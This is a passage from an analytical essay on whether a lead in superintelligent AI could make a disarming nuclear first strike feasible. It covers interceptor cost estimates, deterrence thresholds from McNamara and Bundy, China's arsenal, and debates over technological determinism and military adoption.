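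The CBO's May 2026 estimate for Golden Dome assumed very different prices of $22 million per satellite and $500 per kilogram for launch, according to the space-industry publication Payload. It also assumed that the satellites would need replacing every five years, because atmospheric drag gradually pulls them down, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains. Over 20 years, four sets of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each come to $686 billion. This is consistent with Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026), which puts orbital interceptors at roughly 70 per cent of just over $1 trillion in acquisition costs.

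| | Pimpale | CBO | Pimpale's constellation at a tenth of the CBO's satellite price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 100,000 | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Price of each, before launch | $100,000 | $22 million | $2.2 million |
| First set | $20 billion | $172 billion plus launch | $230 billion |
| Four sets over 20 years | $80 billion | $686 billion plus launch | $920 billion |

Pimpale's interceptor is 220 times cheaper than the CBO's satellite, so he assumes far more than a tenfold saving to reach $20 billion. With a tenfold saving, the first set would cost $230 billion and the constellation about $46 billion a year. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could still afford this, though less easily than he suggests.

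But he seems too pessimistic about how many interceptors the attacker would need. He assumes 10,000 in orbit for each missile launched from the same place, more than ten times the CBO's ratio. The CBO's figure already allows for missiles launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). And a submarine fires only about one missile a minute. Satellites in low orbit travel roughly 450 kilometres in that time, so new interceptors would keep moving into range.

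At the CBO's ratio, a submarine with 16 missiles would require about 12,500 interceptors. At a tenth of the CBO's price, these would cost about $27 billion, excluding launch costs. Pimpale's figure of $20 billion may therefore be roughly right for one submarine, because his two errors largely cancel.

Pimpale's claim that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio is weaker. He writes that if an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would become rational. This compares one interceptor with one missile, but by his own count, the attacker needs 10,000 more interceptors for each missile added to a salvo. Those interceptors would cost $2 billion at his prices, and about $156 million even at the CBO's ratio.

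He could reply that the first strike would destroy most of the extra missiles, and that missiles fired from widely separated places don't each need their own 10,000 interceptors. The rival would then do best to concentrate missiles where they might survive, for example by keeping submarines close together. He accepts that a rival might do this, but notes that submarines kept close together would be easier to find.

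Officials and analysts disagree about what orbital interceptors would cost. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, complained that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he also told Congress in April that the final design might leave out the interceptors because of their cost, Federal News Network reports. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) supports Pimpale on launch, noting that cheaper rockets have made possible a Starlink constellation of more than 10,000 satellites. Pimpale's main doubt is about mass production, which requires a lot of unwritten knowledge that AI may struggle to learn.

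### Surprise or a shield

Pimpale acknowledges that nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed, and he expects the missile defence to take three to five years to build. His two main arguments therefore conflict. The garrison argument requires a rival that suspects nothing, but building the defence that makes up for missed submarines would give that rival years of warning.

The rival could use those years to send launchers out on patrol and keep more submarines at sea. Pimpale himself expects a government that has lost confidence in its submarines to keep its launchers on patrol by default. The attacker would then have to track the launchers after all. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the CBO likewise says in its report the strategic consequences would depend on how an adversary saw the defence and responded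 to it.

Pimpale expects the leader to overcome countermeasures faster than the rival could devise them, but that depends on how long each side needs to adapt. He also argues that orbital interceptors work particularly well against mobile launchers, because each launcher carries only one missile and can't fire a salvo. But a regiment of nine launchers in one area could fire together, which would produce a salvo almost as large as the ten missiles he uses to size his constellation.

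He also suggests that a leader that built everything openly might not need surprise or even an attack, because a rival that saw no chance of retaliating might give in. However, the rival would have to believe that the defence worked, and it would have little reason to while its launchers were dispersed and its submarines were at sea.

The United States already has other reasons to build some of these systems, a point Pimpale could make more of. It is pursuing Golden Dome and plans to launch the first of a new series of radar satellites in 2028. A rival might get used to these systems and leave its launchers in garrison, much as Russia lived with its vulnerability in 2006. But an attacker would be taking a risk by counting on this, since the rival could change its mind at any point during construction.

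### Replies to Pimpale

No nuclear specialist appears to have answered Pimpale in print by early October 2026. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview with 80,000 Hours came out three months before Pimpale's June article, and Wirtz and Stefanick were answering other people. The only direct replies seem to be a few reader comments on AI Frontiers, which published the article. One commenter objects that such strikes couldn't reach silos under hundreds of metres of rock. Some command bunkers are that deep, but a missile silo has to open at the surface.

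*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another essay on the AI side, also relies on missile defence to make a disarming strike plausible. Its author points out that China has only about 600 warheads, so it would find it especially hard to bombard large areas of ocean. Pimpale treats China as a possible attacker, but the 2006 model used nearly five times as many warheads against Russia. China would probably need to build a much larger arsenal first, which would be another warning.

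## How much surviving retaliation is enough to deter?

A plan like Pimpale's doesn't have to work perfectly if the attacker is prepared to lose some of its own cities. Aschenbrenner claims that the leader in AI would win "without taking significant casualties", but doesn't say how many casualties would be significant. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage is "underspecified" and combines many different things. The term doesn't specify how much damage a state would suffer, or accept, in using its advantage. A government that would tolerate no nuclear explosions on its territory needs a far more effective strike than one that would tolerate ten.

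The critics can be vague about this too. Lalwani calls a first strike suicidal if the victim can still inflict "unacceptable damage", but doesn't say how much that is. Winter-Levy's examples are a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons getting through and one submarine with up to 200 warheads escaping. Both would allow an enormous retaliation, so they don't show whether five warheads would be enough. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues write that Fearon expects mutual vulnerability to "annihilation" to persist despite AGI, which sets a much higher standard than the loss of a few cities.

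### Two cities or twenty

Winter-Levy describes two schools among nuclear specialists. Most academics, he says, think that unless an attacker is very confident of destroying every weapon, the number that survive hardly matters. If AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of China's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate America. The other school favours damage limitation, which Winter-Levy says has long been US government policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty.

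Some people go further than the academic majority and argue for minimum deterrence, the view that a force able to destroy a handful of cities is enough. McGeorge Bundy's 1969 essay "To Cap the Volcano" is a classic text for this view. Bundy, who was national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, set about the lowest possible threshold. In 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson, he said that the destruction of one city would be unthinkably horrifying, and that "think-tank analysts" who set acceptable levels of loss were "inhuman". He also expressed confidence in the basic humanity of the world's leaders, and his threshold depends on it, because a leader who cared little about human life might give up a city for a large enough prize.

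In the late 1950s, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea that a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he discussed an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, in which ten hydrogen bombs were enough. Wohlstetter replied that modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs within tolerable limits, but his main objection was that the bombs probably wouldn't reach their targets. Anyone counting a victim's surviving weapons therefore has to subtract those that fail in flight or that the attacker shoots down.

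Supporters of damage limitation also think it could be useful without a war, because China would find American threats to escalate more credible if it believed that the United States could greatly reduce its own losses. Glaser and Fetter rejected this argument in China's case. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, found the broader case for damage limitation persuasive. She said that an attack with 300 weapons is extremely different from one with five, so a state that could reliably destroy 295 of 300 missiles might decide differently about striking.

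Losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two, but the difference matters most to a leader who thinks nuclear war is coming anyway. A leader deciding whether to start one can usually avoid losing any cities by not attacking.

### McNamara's figures

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to put numbers on the threshold. He used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society even after a well-executed surprise attack on American forces. In a top-secret Defense Department memorandum to President Johnson in December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was needed. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds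 of its industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation".

The memorandum includes estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths with existing shelters | Deaths with a nationwide shelter programme | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 17 million | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 32 million | 65% |
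| 400 | 68 million | 51 million | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 74 million | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 95 million | 80% |

On these estimates, 200 warheads fall slightly short of McNamara's standard and 400 exceed it. The table also supports part of Wohlstetter's argument about civil defence, since shelters would prevent about a third of the deaths from 100 warheads. They would prevent only a fifth of the deaths from 1,600, and they would not protect industry.

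Within a few years, officials had changed both the amount of damage they thought necessary and their estimate of how much a given number of weapons would do. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked on these studies at the Pentagon, gave the requirement in a 1971 book as destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the population and only half of industry. They called it a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. They also put the deaths from 100 warheads at about 37 million, one and a half times the 1964 estimate.

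In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) publicly promised any attacker the "certainty of suicide" and said that 400 American weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half its industry. He wanted a level of damage he could rely on to deter under all foreseeable conditions, rather than an estimate of the least that would deter. Enthoven and Smith noted that beyond 200 warheads the extra destruction was small compared with its cost. Bundy was guessing at the least damage that would deter, so he and McNamara could both have been right.

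The 1964 memorandum also projects how many Americans would live in the largest cities by 1970, which helps in comparing two cities with twenty. The totals seem to include suburbs.

| Largest American cities | Share of US population | Share of US industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 25% | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 44% |
| 50 | 46% | 58% |

A victim with few weapons left would probably aim them at the biggest cities. Hitting the two largest instead of the twenty largest would reduce the number of cities hit by 90 per cent, but the number of people living in them by only about 70 per cent. This favours the academic school a little, because the first few surviving weapons threaten far more people each than additional ones would. Americans were also easier to threaten than Soviet citizens, since the ten largest Soviet cities held only about 8 per cent of the Soviet population.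 These figures are old and include people who would survive, so they are more useful for showing how losses grow with the number of weapons than for predicting deaths today.

A few years of improvements to American forces did not make striking first look safe. McNamara estimated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that a Soviet attack on military targets and cities in 1971 could kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans. If the United States struck first, the Soviet response could still kill 28 per cent. An academic of the first school would conclude that a first strike was still ruinous, while a supporter of damage limitation would point out that it might save up to 17 per cent of the population, or about 36 million people.

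McNamara himself wanted some damage limitation, as long as assured destruction took priority. He rejected a programme to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, because it would be very expensive and was probably infeasible. But he thought damage-limiting forces could be worth having without being almost perfect, and that they should guard against more likely risks, including the growth of China's forces. At the time, he did not expect China to have an intercontinental missile until the mid-1970s.

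### What would remain of China's arsenal

China now has a much larger force. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, estimated that it had about 600 warheads. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 60, and one that destroyed 99 per cent would leave six. At 99.9 per cent, an average of 0.6 warheads would survive. The chance that at least one survived would be about 45 per cent if each warhead's survival were independent of the others', though this would not be true of warheads on the same submarine.

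More recent figures don't change this arithmetic much. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's December 2025 report, which put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. But Semafor reports that forecasters expect China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The same three attacks would then leave about 100, ten or one.

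Six surviving warheads are more than enough to deter by Bundy's standard, under which even an attack that was 99.9 per cent effective would carry an unthinkable risk. Sixty are far too few by McNamara's standard, which required the equivalent of 200 to 400 one-megaton warheads. If each of the 60 had a yield of 300 kilotons, together they would do about as much damage as 27 one-megaton warheads (60 × 0.3^(2/3)), because the area a warhead destroys grows with its yield to the power of two-thirds.

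But on the same assumption, China's entire arsenal is equivalent to only about 270 one-megaton warheads, so China might barely meet McNamara's 1964 standard if it fired all its warheads and every one arrived. Hardly anyone thinks the United States could safely attack China today, so the standard seems much higher than deterrence requires. With 60 warheads, China could hit each of America's 50 largest cities, with ten left over.

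Some surviving weapons might not be able to reach the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* noted that China's missile submarines couldn't hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate. A surviving submarine could still threaten America's allies in Asia, but whether that would deter Washington depends on how much an American president cares about losing an allied city such as Tokyo.

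An error in counting could matter more. Schneider quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" the United States had made. Suppose an attacker believes China has 600 warheads when it has 630. If the attack destroys 99 per cent of the warheads the attacker knows about and none of the others, 36 survive instead of six. A counting error of 5 per cent makes the possible retaliation six times as large. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to limit damage to a few cities, because an attacker can't plan for warheads it doesn't know about.

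### What a leader might accept

No calculation of blast damage can determine how much loss a government would find unacceptable. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964), the answer depends on how much people value power, human life and peace. The article described how some analysts expected the Soviet Union, which had lost 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War, to accept similar losses if it could eliminate the United States as a major power. Other analysts started from the same wartime losses and disagreed. Winter-Levy likewise calls this a political question rather than a technological one. He says the answer depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology, and is very difficult to define beforehand.

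McNamara wrote that assured destruction had to deter even in a crisis, when a government's alternatives might look bad enough for it to start a nuclear war. For example, the Soviet Union might attack because it feared an American first strike or was about to lose a limited war. The risk of losing one city might easily deter a leader in an ordinary dispute, but it might not deter one who already expected to lose the country. This helps explain why McNamara wanted so much more destructive power than Bundy thought necessary.

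AI strategists could use the same reasoning. A leader who believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence and then rule permanently might decide that losing several cities was better than losing everything. This is probably their best reply to the academic school, since it doesn't require a perfect strike. Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* come close to it in their remarks about tolerance for damage. Rodriguez said that the stakes would feel extremely high to a country that thought it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but that the danger of getting it wrong would feel just as high.

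A leader frightened enough to accept heavier losses would still have to destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads. Suppose that each surviving warhead destroys one city. If the rival has 600 warheads, a leader who would accept the loss of two cities has to destroy 99.7 per cent of them. A leader desperate enough to accept the loss of twenty cities, which held a third of Americans in McNamara's projection, still has to destroy about 97 per cent. If China had 1,000 warheads, the second leader would have to destroy 98 per cent.

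Missile defence reduces the share of warheads an attacker must destroy before launch. If the attacker could stop 90 per cent of the warheads launched at it, the leader who would accept losing twenty cities could let 200 of China's 600 warheads survive, and would have to destroy only 67 per cent. The leader who would accept losing two would still have to destroy 97 per cent. These figures are averages, so either leader would want some margin for bad luck. But they suggest that a frightened government with a good missile defence would be much harder to deter than one with only the fear or only the defence.

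Deterrence also depends on whether the victim would fire its surviving weapons, and that depends on what it fears. After a disarming strike, the attacker would still have most of its weapons and could threaten to destroy the victim's cities if the victim retaliated. The victim might then do better to hold its fire and bargain. McNamara's analysts considered such restraint in response to a Soviet attack that initially spared American cities. They estimated that 3 to 5 per cent of Americans would die as a side effect of the attack, and that the weapons the Soviet Union had kept back could kill another 18 or 19 per cent. However, a victim that expected surrender to bring permanent subjection would have less reason to hold back, so the belief that makes an attacker more willing to lose cities could also make retaliation more likely.

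Winter-Levy's point that leaders can picture nuclear war far better than defeat in an AI race also counters the argument about stakes, because doubt about the consequences of defeat could greatly reduce the losses a leader would accept to avoid it. As a rough illustration, suppose a leader considers permanent subjection as bad as losing a third of the population, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that losing the race would lead to it. A leader who simply weighs each outcome by its probability would accept losing about 3 per cent of the population to avoid that risk. McNamara projected that the largest American city alone would hold 6 per cent. Bundy's single city would therefore deter this leader, whereas one who was certain of subjection might accept the loss of twenty.

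But Winter-Levy may be too confident that the horror of nuclear war will stay vivid. No country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, and Bundy was already warning in 1978 that "we tend to forget what a nuclear exchange would be like". A rival can't observe how frightened the other government is or how many cities that government would give up, so the rival has a reason to keep more weapons than the minimum needed to deter. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear forces whose essay Semafor summarises, argues that China's leaders expanded their arsenal largely because they believed that looking weak invited American assertiveness. He says their broader aim was to undermine America's confidence in its overall dominance.

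## Does a technical lead turn into military dominance by itself?

Even a government willing to lose some of its own cities would need armed forces that could carry out the strike and a rival that would obey afterwards. Several critics think writers on AI strategy skip these steps and treat inventing a technology as the same as having power. They accuse these writers of technological determinism, the view that technology settles military and political outcomes whatever organisations, opponents and leaders do.

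In a weaker form of determinism, a technology pushes events in a certain direction by rewarding those who use it well, but people can still delay, resist or waste it. The strong form is hard to defend, and few people do so openly. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can adopt the strong form tacitly, and that their interest in leadership and soldiers' experience can hide how much their explanations depend on technology.

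Few critics of the AI strategists use the term "technological determinism". The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, who include the political scientist Michael Horowitz, write that its papers do not accept technological determinism, but they don't say who does. Horowitz was more specific in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he said that statements by Vladimir Putin, Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt suggested AI would have a "potentially deterministic influence" on global politics. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue against determinism without using the term. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that people like Dan Hendrycks write about complete dominance and control, and that technological power doesn't always translate into political power so simply.

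The critics are themselves somewhat determinist about nuclear weapons. Trevor Dupuy, a military historian, didn't believe that technology had decided who won battles, but according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, he thought the hydrogen bomb might be an exception. Horowitz also calls nuclear weapons arguably an exception, because of their unique destructive power. Fearon says they protect a state from conquest whatever its wealth or population, provided it bases them well, which is about as determinist as anything the AI strategists have written. If one technology can override armies and economies, the critics can't rule out on principle that another could override nuclear weapons, so they have to show that superintelligence wouldn't.

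### From an invention to a working force

Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Somebody still has to build the factories and organise production, which involves "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed forces then have to make thousands more before they can use the drones in battle. The people making these decisions want different things, know things that others don't, and are unsure about costs and benefits.

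Private information is a problem because the people who have it may want to hide it. Suppose an air force asks its squadron commanders whether drones could replace their aircraft. The commanders know the answer best, but saying yes could end their careers. Fearon cites a mathematical result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rules out a general solution. The theorem shows, roughly, that with three or more options, any voting rule short of dictatorship will sometimes give a voter a reason to lie about their preferences.

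This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every decision, and governments have methods that work for some. For example, a ministry can give a contract to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bidder's price, so that no firm gains by exaggerating its costs. An AGI could also study the squadrons' flight records instead of asking the commanders. Fearon accepts that some inventions avoid most of these problems, since solving a computational problem can lead almost immediately to a new drug or vaccine. His objection is strongest where many people have to change what they do.

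Horowitz's adoption capacity theory addresses why some armed forces manage such changes better than others. He argues that the spread of a military innovation, and its effect on the balance of power, depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation threatens what a military sees as its main task, or the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots.

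His best example is the aircraft carrier, which the British Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, so they saw the carrier mainly as a base for the battleships' spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Others found this hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Railways, rifles and the telegraph are a similar case. Every country in Europe had them in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them well.

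The history of the aircraft carrier gives AI strategists some support, though. Britain lost its technical lead because of how its navy thought, but the United States gained an advantage that Moscow could not copy. Slow adoption hurts a leader only if a rival adopts faster. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. He also says they might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

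The critics expect AI to spread through a military slowly because it has so many uses. Horowitz compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's view that such technologies take years or decades to spread. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that these technologies have had the most profound military effects, and that they can reinforce the existing balance of power if the leading military has stronger links to the industry behind them. On that account, slow adoption delays the leader's advantage but doesn't prevent it.

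Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single kind of task, so applying his theory to superintelligence is a stretch. If it does apply, some parts of a disarming strike would be much easier to adopt than others. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite pictures needs little new hardware and helps intelligence analysts do a job they already have. A cyberattack might need only a small specialist unit. A network of 100,000 underwater drones needs factories, maintenance crews, and a navy willing to leave much of its submarine hunting to machines. The adoption argument is therefore a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's claim if the strike relies on vast numbers of interceptors, and a smaller one if it relies on hacking.

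### Could AI replace the organisations?

The obvious reply is that a superintelligence would do the slow work itself. Aschenbrenner expects intelligent machines to automate mental and physical labour, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of his book. If they did, they could presumably run the factories, write the procedures and staff the headquarters. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a path in which a state with a large enough lead in AI interferes with its rivals' AI development and builds up a decisive economic, industrial and "eventually military" advantage, which implies that the military step takes time.

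Automation would remove some of the friction. Suppose a plan needs the agreement of 20 offices, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). If AI took over the work of 15 offices and only five still had a say, the chance would rise to about 59 per cent (0.9^5).

But somebody has to decide to cut out those 15 offices. By Horowitz's criteria, this would be about the most disruptive innovation a military could adopt, because it threatens the status of nearly everyone in charge. A determined government could bypass these people by building an automated force alongside the old one. In December 1944, less than eight months before Hiroshima, the United States did something like this on a small scale when it set up a separate air group to drop the atomic bomb. That worked quickly because one small unit could use the weapon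 without any change to the rest of the armed forces.

Building a whole new arms industry would involve far more people. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effects may come in whichever state uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He adds that such a change requires settling who gains and who loses, and that doing so probably depends more on a country's society and government than on its AGI. A superintelligence could tell the Pentagon which shipyard to close, but the members of Congress from that area would still object.

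Fearon cites a report on AI-enabled coups in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. A ruler with such a workforce wouldn't need anyone's consent and would avoid much of the bargaining that slows other governments down. The reply about automation therefore works best for a government that no longer answers to its citizens, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants superintelligence to protect the free world.

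### From a working force to political control

A state with overwhelming forces still has to make its rival comply. If the rival keeps its nuclear weapons, the contest is what Fearon calls an auction rather than a wrestling match, and the side willing to accept more risk of nuclear war tends to win.

A simple model shows where AI would and wouldn't make a difference. Suppose a government would lose V by giving way in a crisis and C in a nuclear war. If standing firm would make the other side give way but create a risk r of war, the government does better to stand firm as long as r × C is less than V. The most risk it will accept is therefore V/C.

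Suppose North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, thinks losing power would be 80 per cent as bad as a nuclear war, while an American president thinks leaving him in power is only 1 per cent as bad. Kim would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 80 per cent and the president only 1 per cent, so Kim would win, whatever the size of the American economy and army.

AI would change the result if it reduced C, the damage America would suffer in a war:

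| Reduction in American losses from AI | Most risk the president would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |
| 99% or more | Any risk |

Even after a 90 per cent reduction, the president couldn't outbid Kim over the survival of his regime. But he could outbid him on a smaller demand, such as cancelling a missile test, if Kim considered giving in to it only 5 per cent as bad as war. A state that led in AI but was far from being able to disarm its rivals might therefore win many smaller disputes. After a 99 per cent reduction, a war would be no worse for the president than giving way, so strength would again decide the contest, as it does in wrestling.

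Fearon accepts that a technical lead can win territory that is not vital. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, whose defenders had no nuclear weapons. His claim is about conquering a nuclear state, or coercing it over something it considers vital. North Korea, his main example, fits the model well.

The North Korean example is less clear-cut than it looks, because nobody had invaded the country in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. China was its ally, and Fearon himself mentions that Seoul is close enough to be dangerously vulnerable to conventional missiles. North Korea was therefore already fairly safe before it had nuclear weapons, though they may have made it safer.

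Fearon also says that the protection depends on North Korea being able to retaliate after a first strike, which is what AI strategists expect a superintelligence to prevent. North Korea's survival is good evidence that explosive economic growth alone would not let a state dominate its nuclear rivals, but it is very little evidence of what would happen to a rival that had lost its deterrent. Winter-Levy's comparison with Russia has the same limit. He says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow because Russia can always threaten steps that add to the risk of nuclear war.

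### The monopoly, Vietnam and Afghanistan

Winter-Levy cites the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. He takes American restraint in that period as a sign that ethical, political and international norms often stop states from using all the power they have.

The early American arsenal was too small to be a good test of whether a technical lead produces dominance by itself. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, according to declassified figures. If each had a yield of about 20 kilotons, all 50 would have done roughly as much damage as four one-megaton warheads (50 × 0.02^(2/3)). McNamara's later standard for assured destruction was the equivalent of 200 to 400 such warheads. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war broke out. American leaders may therefore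 have held back partly because they couldn't have won quickly or without heavy losses, and a leader in AI might not have that problem.

The American nuclear monopoly is evidence that an invention takes time to become a military force. The United States knew how to build atomic bombs in 1945, but by the time it had several hundred, the Soviet Union had tested its own. The monopoly did not stop the Soviets from tightening their control of Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A superintelligence with robot factories might build its arsenal much faster, but it would need to, because being the only ones who knew how to build the bomb gave the Americans surprisingly little control over Soviet behaviour.

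Winter-Levy's other examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology but lost after trying for years to impose its political preferences. These wars show that destroying an enemy's forces and governing its people are different tasks. In Afghanistan, the Americans and their local allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001, but over the next two decades they failed to build a government that could survive without American support.

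An AI strategist could answer that the United States was not fighting for its survival in either war, so it limited the force it used and could withdraw safely. A government that thought defeat meant permanent subjection would accept heavier losses and use more violence. It might also demand much less than the United States wanted in Afghanistan. It could order a disarmed rival to shut down its data centres and hand over its remaining warheads, and punish any refusal from a distance, without having to govern the country.

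This is a good answer if the leader only wants to stop its rival from building superintelligence or nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing if the leader wants to control the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined "decisive strategic advantage", defined it as enough "technological and other advantages" for complete world domination. Such domination would involve governing, or at least supervising, billions of people who hadn't agreed to it. AI surveillance and robot police might make this much cheaper than it was in Afghanistan, but the advantage would then depend on them as well as on the weapons that disarmed the rival.

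### Does the charge fit the AI strategists?

Aschenbrenner sometimes writes like a determinist. According to a reading list from Aalborg University, one of his sections is titled "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage". In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) also says that AI companies' secrets "will determine the outcome of WWIII".

But he says this in a chapter about how badly those companies guard their secrets. He thinks only a government project could protect them from China, and that China might win the race by stealing the technology and building more computing power than the United States. So he believes organisations matter a great deal to who gets superintelligence. He also wants a lead of one or two years, partly to give human decision-makers time to choose well. The charge is fairer when he discusses nuclear weapons, because there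 he mostly leaves organisations out, apart from a passing mention of frictions.

His comparison with the Gulf War is more open to criticism. The coalition's lead in 1991 was in weapons that its forces had already bought, received and trained with, so the war can't show what a lead in inventions is worth. The war also shows how limited a military victory can be. The coalition freed Kuwait, but a large part of the Iraqi army escaped and put down the uprisings that followed, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

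The charge of determinism fits Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang less well, because in the standoff they describe in Time, governments' threats of sabotage can stop the technology from ever producing a winner. Winter-Levy's criticism applies only to what they say would happen if sabotage failed. They illustrate that outcome by comparing the winner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If anything, the comparison supports Winter-Levy, because the Spaniards had better weapons but also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox was killing their enemies.

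The strong form appears in a few of Aschenbrenner's boldest sentences and hardly anywhere in the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and his co-authors all seem to hold the weak form, but so does Fearon when he writes about nuclear weapons.

### Countermeasures need factories too

Critics of the AI strategists can make the opposite mistake if they assume that a threatened state will always find and use a countermeasure. Fearon is usually careful about this, writing that a state's response to a growing threat depends on "many political and organizational circumstances" and that it is "not likely" that AGI could give high confidence in a disarming strike. But by the end of his chapter he concludes that "AGI will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", moving from possibility to certainty much as Aschenbrenner does when arguing the other side.

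In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks that AI, together with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, can already track mobile targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently, including submarines and many missiles. But he also says that no advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or come up with something better. He draws this partly from business, where a company that falls behind for a year can often recover. The comparison may not hold for nuclear weapons, because a state that loses its deterrent for a year may not get the chance to recover. Bracken also says only that each improvement leads to a counter that "tries to offset it", so the counter could fail.

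Countermeasures tend to appear, but that doesn't guarantee that a rival will have one ready every year. If a rival has a 95 per cent chance of matching the leader's progress in any given year, independently of other years, the chance that it falls behind at least once in 20 years is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Even then, the leader might not be able to destroy all of the rival's nuclear forces, or might not notice the opportunity or trust it.

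A better reason for the critics' optimism is that the attacker has to turn many inventions into working forces, while the defender only has to keep some weapons usable. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, so competition between states speeds up adoption. A country that fears for its deterrent should therefore adopt technology faster, though the same applies to a leading country that fears losing its advantage.

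Winter-Levy admits that adaptation is "not a guarantee". He thinks a nuclear state would pay close attention to the safety of its weapons unless something went wrong, but an attentive government can still adapt slowly. He mentions that Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters where the Americans could listen for them, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and that Moscow was slow to change both its submarines and how it used them. The leader in AI would need such a delay to coincide with weaknesses in the rest of its rival's forces, and the United States never had that combination against the Soviet Union.

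Horowitz's theory can help predict which countermeasures will arrive late. Netting and decoy trucks are cheap, and they don't threaten anyone's position. Keeping launchers on patrol all year costs more and disrupts how the missile forces work. Letting submarine captains or missile crews fire without new orders takes power away from the political leadership, so a government that prizes control, as China's does, will probably delay that change longest. But if AI threatens the rival's communications most, the rival would need that change first.

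## Do the objections hold if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt?

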